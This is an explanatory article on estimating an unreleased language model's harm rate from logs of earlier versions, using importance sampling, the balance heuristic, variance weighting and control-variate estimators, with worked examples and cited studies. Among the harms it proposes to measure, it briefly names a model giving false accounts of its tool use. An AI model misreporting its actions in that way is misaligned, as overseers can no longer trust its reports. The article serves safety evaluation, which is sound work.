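# Estimating a new language model's harm rate from the logs of several earlier versions

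## What is being estimated, and how one log can be reweighted

Before a company releases a new version of a language model, someone has to estimate how often it will produce harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon or a false account of what it did with a tool. The company usually has logs of the responses that earlier versions 1 to K gave to users, and people or automated graders have labelled many of those responses as harmful or harmless. It has no such logs for the new version. Multiple importance sampling estimates the new version's behaviour from the old logs by weighting each response according to how likely the new version would be to produce it.

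Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, that most of the tests developers commonly run before a release give limited evidence about how often a misbehaviour will occur in real use. "How often" can also refer to several different rates, which can differ by large factors.

### The harm rate

Write x for a prompt, meaning everything the model has in front of it when it answers, earlier turns of the conversation included, and y for the response. A language model builds y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield many different responses. A model version is then a distribution π(y | x) over responses. The probability it gives to a particular response, under the settings in which it actually runs,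 is that response's propensity. The candidate, written π, is the version awaiting release. A logger, written π_k, is an earlier version whose responses the company recorded. The harm label h(x, y) is 1 if the grader judges the response harmful and 0 if not. The candidate's harm rate is

R(π) = E_x E_{y~π(·|x)} h(x, y)

The inner average is over the responses the candidate might give to one prompt, and the outer average is over the prompts it will receive. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) defines the value of an advertising or news system in the same form, with clicks or reading time in place of h.

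The inner average is easy to forget because a single test run draws one response per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 openly harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always took its most probable next token, but it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them when they drew 10,000 random responses per request. The 74.0% is not a harm rate, since one harmful response in 10,000 is enough to count, but it does mean that most of the requests carried some probability of harm that a single response would almost never reveal.

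The formula estimates the rate of harm per response. The rate per conversation or per user is usually higher, because one harmful response is enough to count the whole conversation or user. If each response were harmful with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others, about 0.2% of 20-response conversations would contain a harmful response, and a user who received 200 responses in a week would have about a 2% chance of seeing one. Real harm clusters in particular conversations, so the other two rates can't be calculated from the response rate alone. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users. These figures measure signs of distress rather than harmful responses, but changing the unit has the same effect. Williams and colleagues had their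 graders label only the final response in each sampled conversation, which gives a rate per response.

The outer average needs a stated population of prompts. The rate over ordinary traffic can differ by orders of magnitude from the rate over attack prompts, which testers choose because they tend to provoke failures. In the system card (safety document) for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI describes a benchmark it built around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that error rates there are "not representative of average production traffic". Such prompts can even mislead about whether a rate rose or fell. Williams and colleagues looked at misbehaviours whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5-series releases. Scores on the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for new responses to a uniform sample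 of ordinary traffic. A developer may want both rates, but they are separate estimates, and reweighting responses does not convert one into the other.

### What the old frequency measures

The fraction of responses labeled harmful in version 3's log estimates R(π_3). The same fraction over all the logs combined estimates an average of the earlier versions' harm rates, weighted by each version's share of the responses. Neither estimate uses any information about the candidate, so both would be the same whether its training had removed the behavior behind half of the old harm or added a behavior that no earlier version had.

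Extending a trend from version to version is no safer, because the versions may have served different prompts. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives a medical example of this problem. One treatment for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%, yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the other treatment mostly to the easier cases. For the same reason, a model version that worked mainly inside a coding product could look safer than one that served open-ended chat.

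Bottou and colleagues wanted to know how changes to the system that places advertisements on Bing's search pages would perform, but a live trial required a complete implementation and typically a couple of months of traffic. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, faced a similar problem with the news on Yahoo's front page. A live test took engineering time and might annoy readers, while the logs covered only the articles displayed, so they didn't show whether a reader would have clicked on a different one. Work of this kind became known as off-policy evaluation. It estimates how one decision rule, or policy, would perform, using data collected under another, which is called the logging policy or behaviour policy. Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger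 Off-Policy Evaluation*, list recommendation, healthcare and advertising among its applications, and mention that successive changes to a production system can produce logs from several policies.

A grader can label any response from a language model, including a new one, whereas Yahoo could not compute what a reader would have done with an article the reader never saw. Bottou and colleagues distinguish replaying data, which requires that the new system and the measure of its errors can both run on stored inputs, from reweighting data, which does not. A developer who has the candidate model can usually replay the data by running the model on the logged prompts and grading the results, an alternative to reweighting that was often unavailable in advertising.

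### Reweighting one log

Li and colleagues used a log in which the page had picked articles at random, and kept only the visits where the new policy would have picked the same article. With twenty articles to choose from, that keeps one visit in twenty. Two language models seldom write the same long response word for word, so matching would leave almost nothing. Importance sampling keeps every response and gives it a weight. For one prompt and one logger π_1,

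Σ_y π(y|x) h(x, y) = Σ_y π_1(y|x) · [π(y|x) / π_1(y|x)] · h(x, y)

= E_{y~π_1(·|x)} [w(x, y) h(x, y)], where w(x, y) = π(y|x) / π_1(y|x)

The first line multiplies and divides by the same number. The second reads the result as an average over the logger's responses. The ratio w is the importance weight: above 1 for a response the candidate favours more than the logger did, below 1 for one it favours less. Averaging over prompts adds no new factor, because the probability of the prompt would stand in both the numerator and the denominator and so cancels, provided the logged prompts come from the population of interest. With n logged responses the estimate is

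R̂ = (1/n) Σ_i w_i h_i

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many hypothetical logs equals R(π). This holds when the logger's probability exceeds zero wherever the candidate's probability and the quantity being averaged are both non-zero (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). Angell and colleagues require the stronger condition that the logger could have produced every response the candidate can. Owen's condition is enough for the estimate above, because a harmless response adds zero whatever its weight.

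Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with these invented probabilities, and the log holds 1,000 responses in exactly the expected proportions:

| Response | Harm label | Logger's propensity | Candidate's propensity | Importance weight | Times logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 500 |
| Harmless general answer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.7 | 400 |
| Harmful instructions | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 100 |

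The raw harm frequency is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, which is the logger's true rate but five times the candidate's. Each harmful response has a weight of 0.2, so the reweighted estimate is 100 × 0.2 / 1,000, or 2%, which is the candidate's true rate on this prompt.

The method has passed tests on live systems. Bottou and colleagues multiplied the score an advertisement needed for a prominent place by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, and logged 22 million search pages over five weeks. They used that log to estimate the effect of a lower threshold. The estimates closely matched the results from a second group of pages, served in the same weeks with the threshold about 18% lower. Each page involved only one random number, whereas a response of several hundred tokens involves several hundred random draws. The response's weight is the product of the ratios for all those draws, so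 it can be much further from 1.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights waste data. If a handful of responses carry most of the total weight, the rest hardly affect the estimate. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

which equals n when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Owen obtains it from the variance of a weighted average: with fixed weights and independent values of equal variance, the average is as precise as an unweighted one over n_eff values. In the table's example it is about 847 out of 1,000. Owen also describes a simulation of overrunning software projects in which 10,000 weighted draws had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one draw held 43% of the weight.

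An effective sample size that low is a clear warning, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the formula leaves out h. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, consider the extreme case where the sampling distribution and the target are identical. Every weight is then 1 and the effective sample size is n, yet the relative error in estimating a rare event's probability grows without limit as the event gets rarer.

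The same thing happens in the three-response example if the logger was the safer model. Let the logger's propensities be 0.80, 0.199 and 0.001, and the candidate's 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. A harmful response now has a weight of 20, and 1,000 logged responses contain one on average. If the log contains exactly one, the estimate is 2% and the effective sample size is about 734. About 37% of such logs contain none, which makes the estimate zero but raises the effective sample size to about 998. Judged by the variance of the estimate, 1,000 logged responses measure the harm rate about as precisely as 49 new responses from the candidate.

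Reweighted logs can also give a smaller error than the same number of new responses. In the table's example, the logger produced the harmful response five times as often as the candidate would, and by the same measure its 1,000 responses are worth about 5,400 new ones. Angell and colleagues deliberately use this effect. They alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered version and reweight the results, which matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A developer reusing old logs can't alter the models that produced them.

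Elvira and colleagues suggest fixing this by multiplying each weight by the absolute value of h before applying the formula. When h is a label of 0 or 1, this leaves only the harmful cases. The formula then gives 100 for one example and 1 for the other, whose log contains a single harmful response.

### Four premises

A reweighted log gives the candidate's harm rate only if four things hold.

1. The loggers cover the candidate's harmful responses. The bare minimum is support: every harmful response the candidate can give had a non-zero probability in the logs. Harm without support enters the estimate as zero, and an average weight slightly below 1 may be the only trace of it. Overlap, the amount of probability the loggers gave to the responses the candidate tends to give, governs how unequal the weights become. With several logs it is enough that the loggers have support between them.

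2. All propensities are known, the loggers' as well as the candidate's. Agarwal and colleagues call this "a very mild assumption", on the ground that the operator controlled the old policies and can store their code. It is less mild for a language model, whose propensities also depend on the sampling settings and hidden instructions in force on the day.

3. Prompts and harm labels mean the same across versions. The derivation uses one population of prompts and one function h for every log. In its 2025 account of sensitive conversations, OpenAI cautions that its definitions and measuring tools change, so that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones".

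4. The logs contain enough harmful cases. Even when the samples come straight from the distribution of interest, Owen calculates, an event of probability ε takes about 100/ε draws to estimate with a standard error of a tenth of its value. For harm in one response out of 10,000 that is a million responses, of which about 100 would be harmful.

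## How the balance heuristic pools several logs

When a company has logs from K versions, it has to decide whose propensity goes in the denominator of each weight. Let version k supply n_k of the n responses, so that its share is α_k = n_k / n. The obvious choice is to weight each response as if its own log were the only one, and then average over all n:

R̂_naive = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_{i from k} h(x_i, y_i) · π(y_i|x_i) / π_k(y_i|x_i)

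Agarwal and colleagues call this the naive estimator. The balance heuristic uses one denominator for every response, the pooled mixture of all the loggers:

R̂_bal = (1/n) Σ_i h(x_i, y_i) · π(y_i|x_i) / π_avg(y_i|x_i), where π_avg(y|x) = Σ_k α_k π_k(y|x)

Suppose the company holds 500 responses from each of the two loggers in the previous section's three-response example. Version A is the riskier logger and version B is the safer one. The candidate's true harm rate is again 2%.

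| Response | Version A's propensity | Version B's propensity | Pooled mixture | Candidate's propensity | Naive weight if A wrote it | Naive weight if B wrote it | Balanced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.875 | 1.08 |
| Harmless general answer | 0.40 | 0.199 | 0.2995 | 0.28 | 0.7 | 1.41 | 0.93 |
| Harmful instructions | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0505 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.396 |

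Under the naive rule, the same harmful text counts 100 times as much if B wrote it as if A did. A's log holds about 50 harmful responses, which together add 50 × 0.2 / 1,000, or 1%, to the estimate. The other 1% of the true 2% rate has to come from B's log, which holds half a harmful response on average. About 61% of such logs hold none, which leaves the estimate close to 1%, and a single harmful response from B raises it to about 3%. The naive estimate therefore averages 2% over many pairs of logs but is almost never near 2% for any one pair.

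With the balance heuristic, each harmful response has a weight of 0.396. Fifty harmful responses out of 1,000 give an estimate of 1.98%, and one more, from either version, would raise it to 2.02%. The standard error is about 0.27 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the naive estimate from the same responses.

### The computation

1. Count the responses from each version and divide by the total to get the shares α_k.
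2. Run the candidate over each logged prompt and response, read off the probability it gives to each token of the response after everything that precedes it, and multiply these together. The product is π(y|x). Nobody has to generate any new text.
3. Do the same with all K old versions, including the K − 1 that had nothing to do with that response.
4. Average the K propensities, each counted by its share α_k. This gives π_avg(y|x).
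5. Divide the candidate's propensity by the average, multiply by the harm label, add up over all responses and divide by n.

Step 3 requires the company to keep all its old versions in a state where it can still run them. The naive estimator uses one logger propensity per response, which the serving system may have stored when it produced the response. The balance heuristic also needs the probability that each of the other versions would have given the same response. Version 2's log can't contain that probability for version 5, because version 5 didn't exist yet. The extra probabilities also add computation. For N distributions with one draw from each, *Generalized Multiple Importance Sampling* (Elvira, Martino and colleagues, 2015) counts N evaluations of the sampling densities under the naive rule and N² with the full mixture. For n responses and K loggers, the counts are n and nK.

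The estimate needs propensities only for harmful responses, since harmless ones add nothing to it. With six old versions and 100 harmful responses in a million, that is 600 logger propensities and 100 from the candidate. Checks on the weights as a whole, such as the effective sample size, also need propensities for the harmless responses, or for a random sample of them. Splitting the loggers into groups reduces the number of propensities further, because the candidate's propensity for each response is then divided by the mixture for that response's own group. *Efficient Multiple Importance Sampling Estimators* (2015) proves that the variance of this grouped estimator lies between those of the naive estimator and the full mixture.

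Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Software usually reports log-probabilities, and averaging those before exponentiating gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is never larger than π_avg and can be far smaller. For the harmful response in the table, it would be 0.01 instead of 0.0505, and the estimated harm rate would be about 10%. Averaging the versions' probabilities token by token is also a mistake. Each response came from a single version, so the average has to be over the probabilities of whole responses.

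### Unbiasedness and support

The proof takes three lines. Version k contributes n_k responses, each drawn from π_k, so

E[R̂_bal] = (1/n) Σ_k n_k E_x Σ_y π_k(y|x) · h(x, y) π(y|x) / π_avg(y|x)

= E_x Σ_y [Σ_k α_k π_k(y|x)] · h(x, y) π(y|x) / π_avg(y|x)

= E_x Σ_y h(x, y) π(y|x) = R(π)

The bracket in the second line is π_avg by definition, so it cancels the denominator. The cancellation works wherever π_avg exceeds zero, so each harmful response the candidate might give has to be possible under at least one logger, not necessarily all of them.

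In the naive estimator, each π_k must cancel within its own log, so every logger must have support. Suppose version B could never produce the harmful instructions, so its propensity is 0 rather than 0.001. B's half of the naive average then contributes nothing, and the estimate approaches 1%, half the true rate, as the company collects more data. With the balance heuristic, the pooled mixture becomes 0.05 and the weight becomes 0.4, so the estimate is still 2% on average. A version that refused a whole class of requests therefore does not bias the balanced estimate, as long as another version sometimes complied.

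The balanced weight is the same whichever version wrote the response. Veach's thesis chapter *Multiple Importance Sampling* (1997) traces the name to this property, because the contributions are "balanced" across the sampling techniques. A company that merged its logs and lost the version tags could still compute the estimate if it knew what share of the responses came from each version. *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2019) argues more broadly that partial knowledge of the logging policies can be enough if the mixture policy itself is estimated. The tags are still worth keeping, because the usual standard error depends on them.

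### Fixed and random counts

The balance heuristic is also called deterministic mixture weighting because the number of responses from each logger is fixed, although the responses themselves are random. Sbert and Elvira (2019), in *Generalizing the Balance Heuristic Estimator in Multiple Importance Sampling*, contrast it with a random mixture, in which each draw first picks a sampling distribution at random, so the number from each one varies by chance. Both schemes use the same weights and give unbiased estimates, but fixing the counts removes a source of noise.

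He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, give the exact saving. Write μ_k for the expected value of h·π/π_avg over version k's responses. Fixing the counts then lowers the variance by

(1/n) Σ_k α_k (μ_k − R(π))²

In the example, μ_A is 3.96% and μ_B is 0.04%. If the split between versions were random, a log that happened to contain 520 responses from A would tend to give too high an estimate. Taking exactly 500 from each removes this source of error and lowers the variance by about 5%.

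The reduction in variance can be much larger. Elvira and colleagues took two bell curves, centred at −3 and 3, as the sampling distributions and their equal mixture as the target. With two draws, the variance of the estimated mean is 0.5 with fixed counts, 5 with random counts, and about 4.4 × 10^16 under the naive rule, where a draw from one curve that falls towards the centre of the other has a denominator close to zero. They also proved that, whenever the shares are equal, the variance under the naive rule is at least as large as with random counts, which is at least as large as with fixed counts.

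A company doesn't normally choose in advance how many responses each version will serve, but it can treat the observed counts as fixed if they did not depend on what the responses contained. Withdrawing a version because it gave a notorious harmful answer would violate this condition, since the size of that version's log would then depend on its contents. If the condition holds, the analyst can calculate the standard error from the spread of h·π/π_avg within each version's log, which requires version tags. Without the tags, the analyst can treat the whole pool as random draws from the mixture, which usually overstates the standard error slightly.

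### How close to the best possible

The balance heuristic comes from computer graphics. To find the brightness of a point on a surface, a renderer averages the light arriving from many directions. It can choose these directions at random either by following how the surface reflects light or by aiming at the lamps. Aiming at the lamps works well for a small lamp and a dull surface but badly for a large lamp and a polished surface, while the reverse is true of following the reflection. In *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering*, Veach and Guibas (1995) took samples both ways and studied how best to combine them.

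They considered every estimator of the form

R̂_ω = Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_{i from k} ω_k(x_i, y_i) · h(x_i, y_i) π(y_i|x_i) / π_k(y_i|x_i)

(in the notation used here), where the functions ω_k divide the credit for each possible response among the loggers. Setting ω_k to the constant α_k gives the naive estimator. Setting it to α_k π_k/π_avg gives the balance heuristic, so a logger gets credit for a response in proportion to how many copies of it one would expect from that log. Their result is that for any such estimator

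Var(R̂_bal) ≤ Var(R̂_ω) + (1/min_k n_k − 1/n) · R(π)²

The conditions are that the samples are independent, that each count is fixed and at least one, that the ω_k sum to 1 wherever h·π is non-zero, and that ω_k is zero wherever π_k is zero. The proof also relies on an assumption about the sign of the ω_k that nobody stated at the time.

When harm is rare, the extra term is usually small because it is proportional to the square of the harm rate. In the two-version example it is less than 6% of the balanced variance. If the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the smallest log holds 1% of the responses, the term is about 1% of the variance we would get by sampling the same total number of new responses from the candidate. But a very small log makes the guarantee too loose to be useful. If one version supplied a single response, the extra term is nearly R(π)², so the guarantee would allow a standard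 error as large as the harm rate.

The gap also matters when one sampling distribution is almost ideal on its own. For a harm rate, that would be the distribution of a logger that produced almost only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the candidate does. Veach recommends sharper weights for such cases, for example by squaring each α_k π_k before dividing. Logs of ordinary use are unlikely to come from a logger like that.

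Because of the extra term, the 1995 bound doesn't rule out that the naive estimator might sometimes be slightly better. Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2017 that it never is. If every logger has support, then

Var(R̂_bal) ≤ Var(R̂_naive)

with nothing added. *Efficient Multiple Importance Sampling Estimators* had already stated the same inequality two years earlier for one draw from each distribution. That case is less special than it looks, since one can treat every response as coming from its own logger, even if many of those loggers are identical. Agarwal and colleagues begin their proof with this relabelling, which makes K equal to n and gives every logger the same share.

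A variance is an average square minus a squared average, and the proof compares the two parts separately. For the average squares, the naive formula contains the average of 1/π_k at each possible response where the balanced formula contains 1/π_avg. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ_k 1/π_k) · (Σ_k π_k) ≥ K²

which means that the average of the reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average. For the harmful response in the table the two numbers are 505 and 19.8, and this is where nearly all of the naive estimator's extra variance comes from. As for the squared averages, every logger in the naive estimator has the same expected value R(π), so the formula subtracts K·R(π)². In the balanced estimator the expected values μ_k differ from logger to logger but still average R(π). A second use of Cauchy-Schwarz shows that the sum of their squares is at least K·R(π)², so the balanced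 formula subtracts at least as much from a total that is no larger.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the gain with a sequence of classifiers trained on growing amounts of data, rather like successive model versions. They trained the new policy on 35% of the training set, one logger on 30%, and the other on between 2% and 20%. On all three datasets, the balanced estimate's variance never exceeded the naive estimate's. The advantage grew as the two loggers became less alike and shrank when the weaker logger supplied more of the data. They also found that dropping a log can improve even the balanced estimate.

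### Weights below zero

Between the graphics papers and off-policy evaluation stands Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, which combined the mixture with a correction known as a control variate. The correction uses the fact that each logger's propensities must add up to 1. By the same argument as in the unbiasedness proof, the average

Z = (1/n) Σ_i π_A(y_i|x_i) / π_avg(y_i|x_i)

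has an expected value of exactly 1. If it comes out at 1.03, the log happens to contain too many of the responses that version A favoured. A favoured harmful ones, so the harm estimate is probably too high as well, and the analyst can subtract a multiple of the excess:

R̂_cv = R̂_bal − β(Z − 1)

A regression on the logged responses gives the coefficient β. With more than two loggers, there are several such averages, each with its own coefficient. He and Owen show that with the best coefficients, the variance is never greater than that from the best single log alone, however bad the other logs are. Agarwal and colleagues, who brought the balance heuristic into off-policy evaluation, left control variates for later work because of the extra computation.

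*Optimal Multiple Importance Sampling* (Kondapaneni, Vévoda and colleagues, 2019) derives the functions ω_k that minimise the variance, with no restriction on their sign. The result is the same estimator that Owen and Zhou had proposed. Its weights can be negative, so Veach's bound may not hold for them. His proof relies on a sum of squares being at most the square of the sum, which is true if all the terms are non-negative but can fail otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, with three sampling distributions and one draw from each, the balance heuristic had a variance of about 1.3. According to the bound, no other weighting could go below about 0.8, but the optimal weights reached 0.3.

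The two-version example also exceeds the bound. With the best β, about 0.17, the variance of the harm estimate is 41% lower than under the balance heuristic, while the bound would allow an improvement of less than 6%. In the corrected estimate, each refusal by version B contributes a small negative amount and each refusal by version A contributes a positive amount, and these contributions cancel on average.

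Sbert, Havran and Szirmay-Kalos (2018), in *Multiple importance sampling revisited*, found that a separate bound in Veach's thesis, on the gain from taking unequal numbers of samples, doesn't hold. Sbert and Elvira let the coefficients in the denominator differ from the sample shares, and proved that the best coefficients beat the balance heuristic except in degenerate cases. Hua, Grittmann and Slusallek (2025), in *Correct your balance heuristic*, multiply the standard weights by correction factors that they tune during rendering, and write that "a general optimal solution has yet to be found" for all the problems that arise in practice. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025), a survey, still gives the full mixture as the minimum-variance choice of denominator. This is consistent with the estimator of Kondapaneni and colleagues, which keeps that denominator and changes the numerator.

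For a harm rate, the improvement is likely to be much smaller than 41%. The correction helps only to the extent that Z varies with the number of harmful responses, and when harm is rare, that number can account for only a little of the variation in Z. In the example, about 5% of the logged responses are harmful. If 1 in 10,000 were harmful and the ratios in Z varied as much as they do now, the correction could remove only about a thousandth of the variance. It would also require every logger's propensities for the harmless responses. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn against discarding these responses, because they no longer contribute zero. In a log of a million responses with 100 harmful ones, keeping them means scoring 10,000 times as many responses.

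## When an older log should count for less

The balance heuristic never has a larger variance than naive pooling, but an analyst can sometimes do better still by throwing a log away. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrate this with two equally common prompts, two possible responses to each, and payoffs of 10 and 1 in place of harm labels:

| Prompt | Response | Payoff | Logger 1's propensity | Logger 2's propensity | Candidate's propensity |
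|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | y₁ | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| x₁ | y₂ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| x₂ | y₁ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| x₂ | y₂ | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The candidate's average payoff is 8.2, and logger 2 resembles the candidate far more than logger 1 does. With one response from each logger, the estimate of that payoff has a variance of 64.27 under naive pooling and 12.43 under the balance heuristic. Dropping logger 1's response lowers the variance to 4.27.

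After reweighting, a response from logger 2 contributes 8.9 nine times in ten and 2 otherwise. A response from logger 1 contributes 40 one time in five and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 8.2, but an equal average of the two is dominated by logger 1's noise. Write v_k for the variance of h·π/π_k over version k's responses, with the payoff standing in for h here. Naively adding n_1 responses from logger 1 to n_2 responses from logger 2 helps only if

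v_1 / v_2 < 2 + n_1 / n_2

In the example, the ratio of variances is about 59, above the limit of 3. The balance heuristic reduces the damage by cutting the value of 40 to 14.5. But it also changes logger 2's values from 8.9 and 2 to 14.5 and 0.44, so a log that was steady on its own becomes noisier.

### Weights set by variance

Instead of dropping logger 1's data, the analyst can shrink its influence. Let R̂_k be the estimate from log k alone, reweighted with its own propensities. The variance-weighted estimator is

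R̂_var = Σ_k λ_k R̂_k, where λ_k = (n_k / v_k) / Σ_j (n_j / v_j)

and its variance is 1 / Σ_k (n_k / v_k). Agarwal and colleagues prove that no other fixed, non-negative weighting of the separate estimates does better. An additional log can only enlarge the sum in the denominator, so with the correct weights more data never hurts. In the example, logger 1 gets about 2% of the weight and logger 2 about 98%. The variance is 4.20 (the paper prints 4.19), slightly below the 4.27 from logger 2 alone.

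Variance weighting beats the balance heuristic by a wide margin here, but it is easy to find cases where it does worse. Suppose version A gives weapon instructions in 2% of its responses and false accounts of its tool use in 0.05%, and version B has these rates swapped. The candidate does each in 1% of its responses, and each log holds 500 responses. The two logs have the same v_k, so variance weighting gives them equal weight, which is the same as naive pooling. The standard error is then 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for the balance heuristic. Each log is good evidence about one harm and poor evidence about the other. A single weight per log can't reflect that, but the balance heuristic can because it weights each response separately.

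Agarwal and colleagues found no theoretical rule for which estimator would perform better, so they compared them on the classifiers described in the previous section. The task was to attach several labels at once to items from three datasets (Scene, Yeast and LYRL), and the reward was the number of labels a classifier got right. The weaker logger's log ranged from a tenth to nine times the size of the other's. The researchers could calculate the variances exactly because the classifiers give an explicit probability to every set of labels. Variance weighting performed better when v_1 and v_2 were far apart, and the balance heuristic performed better when they were close.

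### Adding a model of expected harm

Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020) called this choice a dilemma in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* and found an estimator that is at least as good as either option. It combines the balance heuristic with a control variate, which is a quantity whose true average the analyst already knows. The difference between that average and the sample average can help correct the estimate.

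Their control variate is a model of expected harm. Let q(x, y) be the predicted probability that the grader will label response y harmful, and let q(x, π) be the average of that prediction over everything the candidate might answer to prompt x. The estimator is

R̂_eff = (1/n) Σ_i [ q(x_i, π) + (π(y_i|x_i) / π_avg(y_i|x_i)) · (h_i − q(x_i, y_i)) ]

For each logged response, the analyst subtracts the harm predicted by the model q from the actual label, reweights the difference, and adds back the harm q predicts for the candidate. Reweighting the logged responses reproduces the candidate's average, so the two predictions cancel on average whatever q is. An inaccurate q therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. This requires exact propensities and a q fitted on other data. Kallus and colleagues meet the second requirement by cross-fitting, in which they split each log into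 parts and fit q on some parts before applying it to the rest.

If q is correct, the variance is

(1/n) · { E_avg[(π/π_avg)² σ²(x, y)] + Var_x[q(x, π)] }

where E_avg averages over prompts and the pooled mixture's responses, and σ² is the variance of the label when the grader sees the same response repeatedly. Kallus and colleagues prove that no estimator in a class covering all the previous ones can have a lower variance. In Agarwal and colleagues' example it is zero, because the payoffs are fixed and the candidate's average payoff is the same on both prompts.

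The optimal weights do not depend on which version wrote the response. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, write the variance in terms of the log sizes:

Var_x[q(x, π)] / n + E_x Σ_y π(y|x)² σ²(x, y) / Σ_k n_k π_k(y|x)

Every count n_k appears only in a denominator, so a larger log can never raise the variance. If the model of expected harm is good enough, π_avg already down-weights an older log as much as necessary.

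Calculating q(x, π) exactly requires a sum over every possible response. That sum has ten terms for a classifier with ten possible answers, but a language model has too many possible responses to sum over. The practical substitute is to sample new responses from the candidate, which a later section compares with reweighting.

The fitted model, q, also has to be good. Kallus and colleagues tested their method by turning two datasets of handwritten digits into logs, with a reward of 1 for the right digit and 0 otherwise. The candidate was a trained classifier. One logger was a mixture of 95% that classifier and 5% random guessing, and the other was 5% classifier and 95% random guessing. The ranking of the older estimators changed with the dataset and the log sizes, while the new ones generally did better. Fitting q to minimise the estimate's variance usually improved on an ordinary regression.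 Doing so while treating the log sizes as fixed, instead of random, reduced the error by up to 45%.

### A correction without a harm model

Huh and Seo avoid the harm model by returning to the previous section's control variate, which needs only the loggers' propensities. With one average Z_k of π_k/π_avg for each version k, the estimator is

R̂_opt = R̂_bal − Σ_k β_k (Z_k − 1)

The coefficients solve K linear equations, Tβ = c, where

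T_jk = the average of π_k/π_avg over version j's responses

c_j = the average of h·π/π_avg over version j's responses

T is a K by K matrix, and each entry measures how likely version k is to produce version j's responses, relative to the pool. If all the versions were identical, every entry would be 1. Only the K numbers in c depend on harm labels. In the earlier example with a riskier version A and a safer version B, the diagonal entries of T are 1.12, the off-diagonal entries are 0.88, and the entries of c are 3.96% for A and 0.04% for B. The solution is β_A = 0.094 and β_B = −0.074. The coefficients always add up to the candidate's harm rate, which is 2% here.

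Huh and Seo prove that, with known propensities and cross-fitting, the estimator is unbiased and has the smallest large-sample variance in a class of estimators that includes naive pooling, the balance heuristic and variance weighting. Its remaining disadvantage against the estimator of Kallus and colleagues depends on how closely a weighted sum of the loggers' propensities can match q·π. In the two-logger example, such a sum matches it exactly, so the variance is again zero.

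The experiments use the same 95% and 5% mixtures on the Letter, OptDigits, PenDigits and SatImage datasets. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated success rate, in percentage points, over 200 trials with known propensities. In these trials, the logger resembling the candidate supplied one response for every ten from the other logger.

| Estimator | Letter | OptDigits | PenDigits | SatImage |
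|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pooling | 2.12 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.38 |
| Balance heuristic | 1.36 | 2.50 | 1.68 | 1.85 |
| Variance weighting | 1.22 | 1.54 | 1.12 | 1.58 |
| Kallus and colleagues | 1.23 | 2.04 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| Huh and Seo | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.04 |

Kallus and colleagues' theoretically optimal estimator did worse than variance weighting on three of the four datasets. Its reward model was a logistic regression, which was probably too simple for the task. When the proportions were reversed, so that the similar logger supplied ten times as much data, Kallus and colleagues' estimator and Huh and Seo's were almost equally accurate.

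Across all the designs Huh and Seo tested, their estimator had a lower error than naive pooling, the balance heuristic and variance weighting in all 276 comparisons with known propensities, and in 262 of 276 with estimated ones. With ten loggers on the Letter dataset, its root-mean-square error was 0.45% of the true value, compared with 1.13% to 1.33% for the other three methods. In a simulation with five loggers and a million responses, it was 0.020%, compared with 0.054% for variance weighting and 0.073% for the balance heuristic.

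These tests suit the method unusually well. Every logger is a mixture of the candidate and random guessing, so a weighted sum of any two loggers equals the candidate exactly. The candidate is also right most of the time, which makes q·π close to π. Much of the noise in the older estimates then comes from chance variation in how many logged answers agree with the candidate's, and the correction removes that noise. The gain is likely to be far smaller for a rare harm, for the reason given in the previous section.

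### Three to ten versions and few harmful cases

Variance weighting requires each v_k, which the analyst usually has to estimate from the same log. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few hundred responses per logger were enough to get close to the optimal variance, but nearly every response in their data carried information about the payoff. When harm is rare, the estimate of v_k depends on the few harmful responses in log k.

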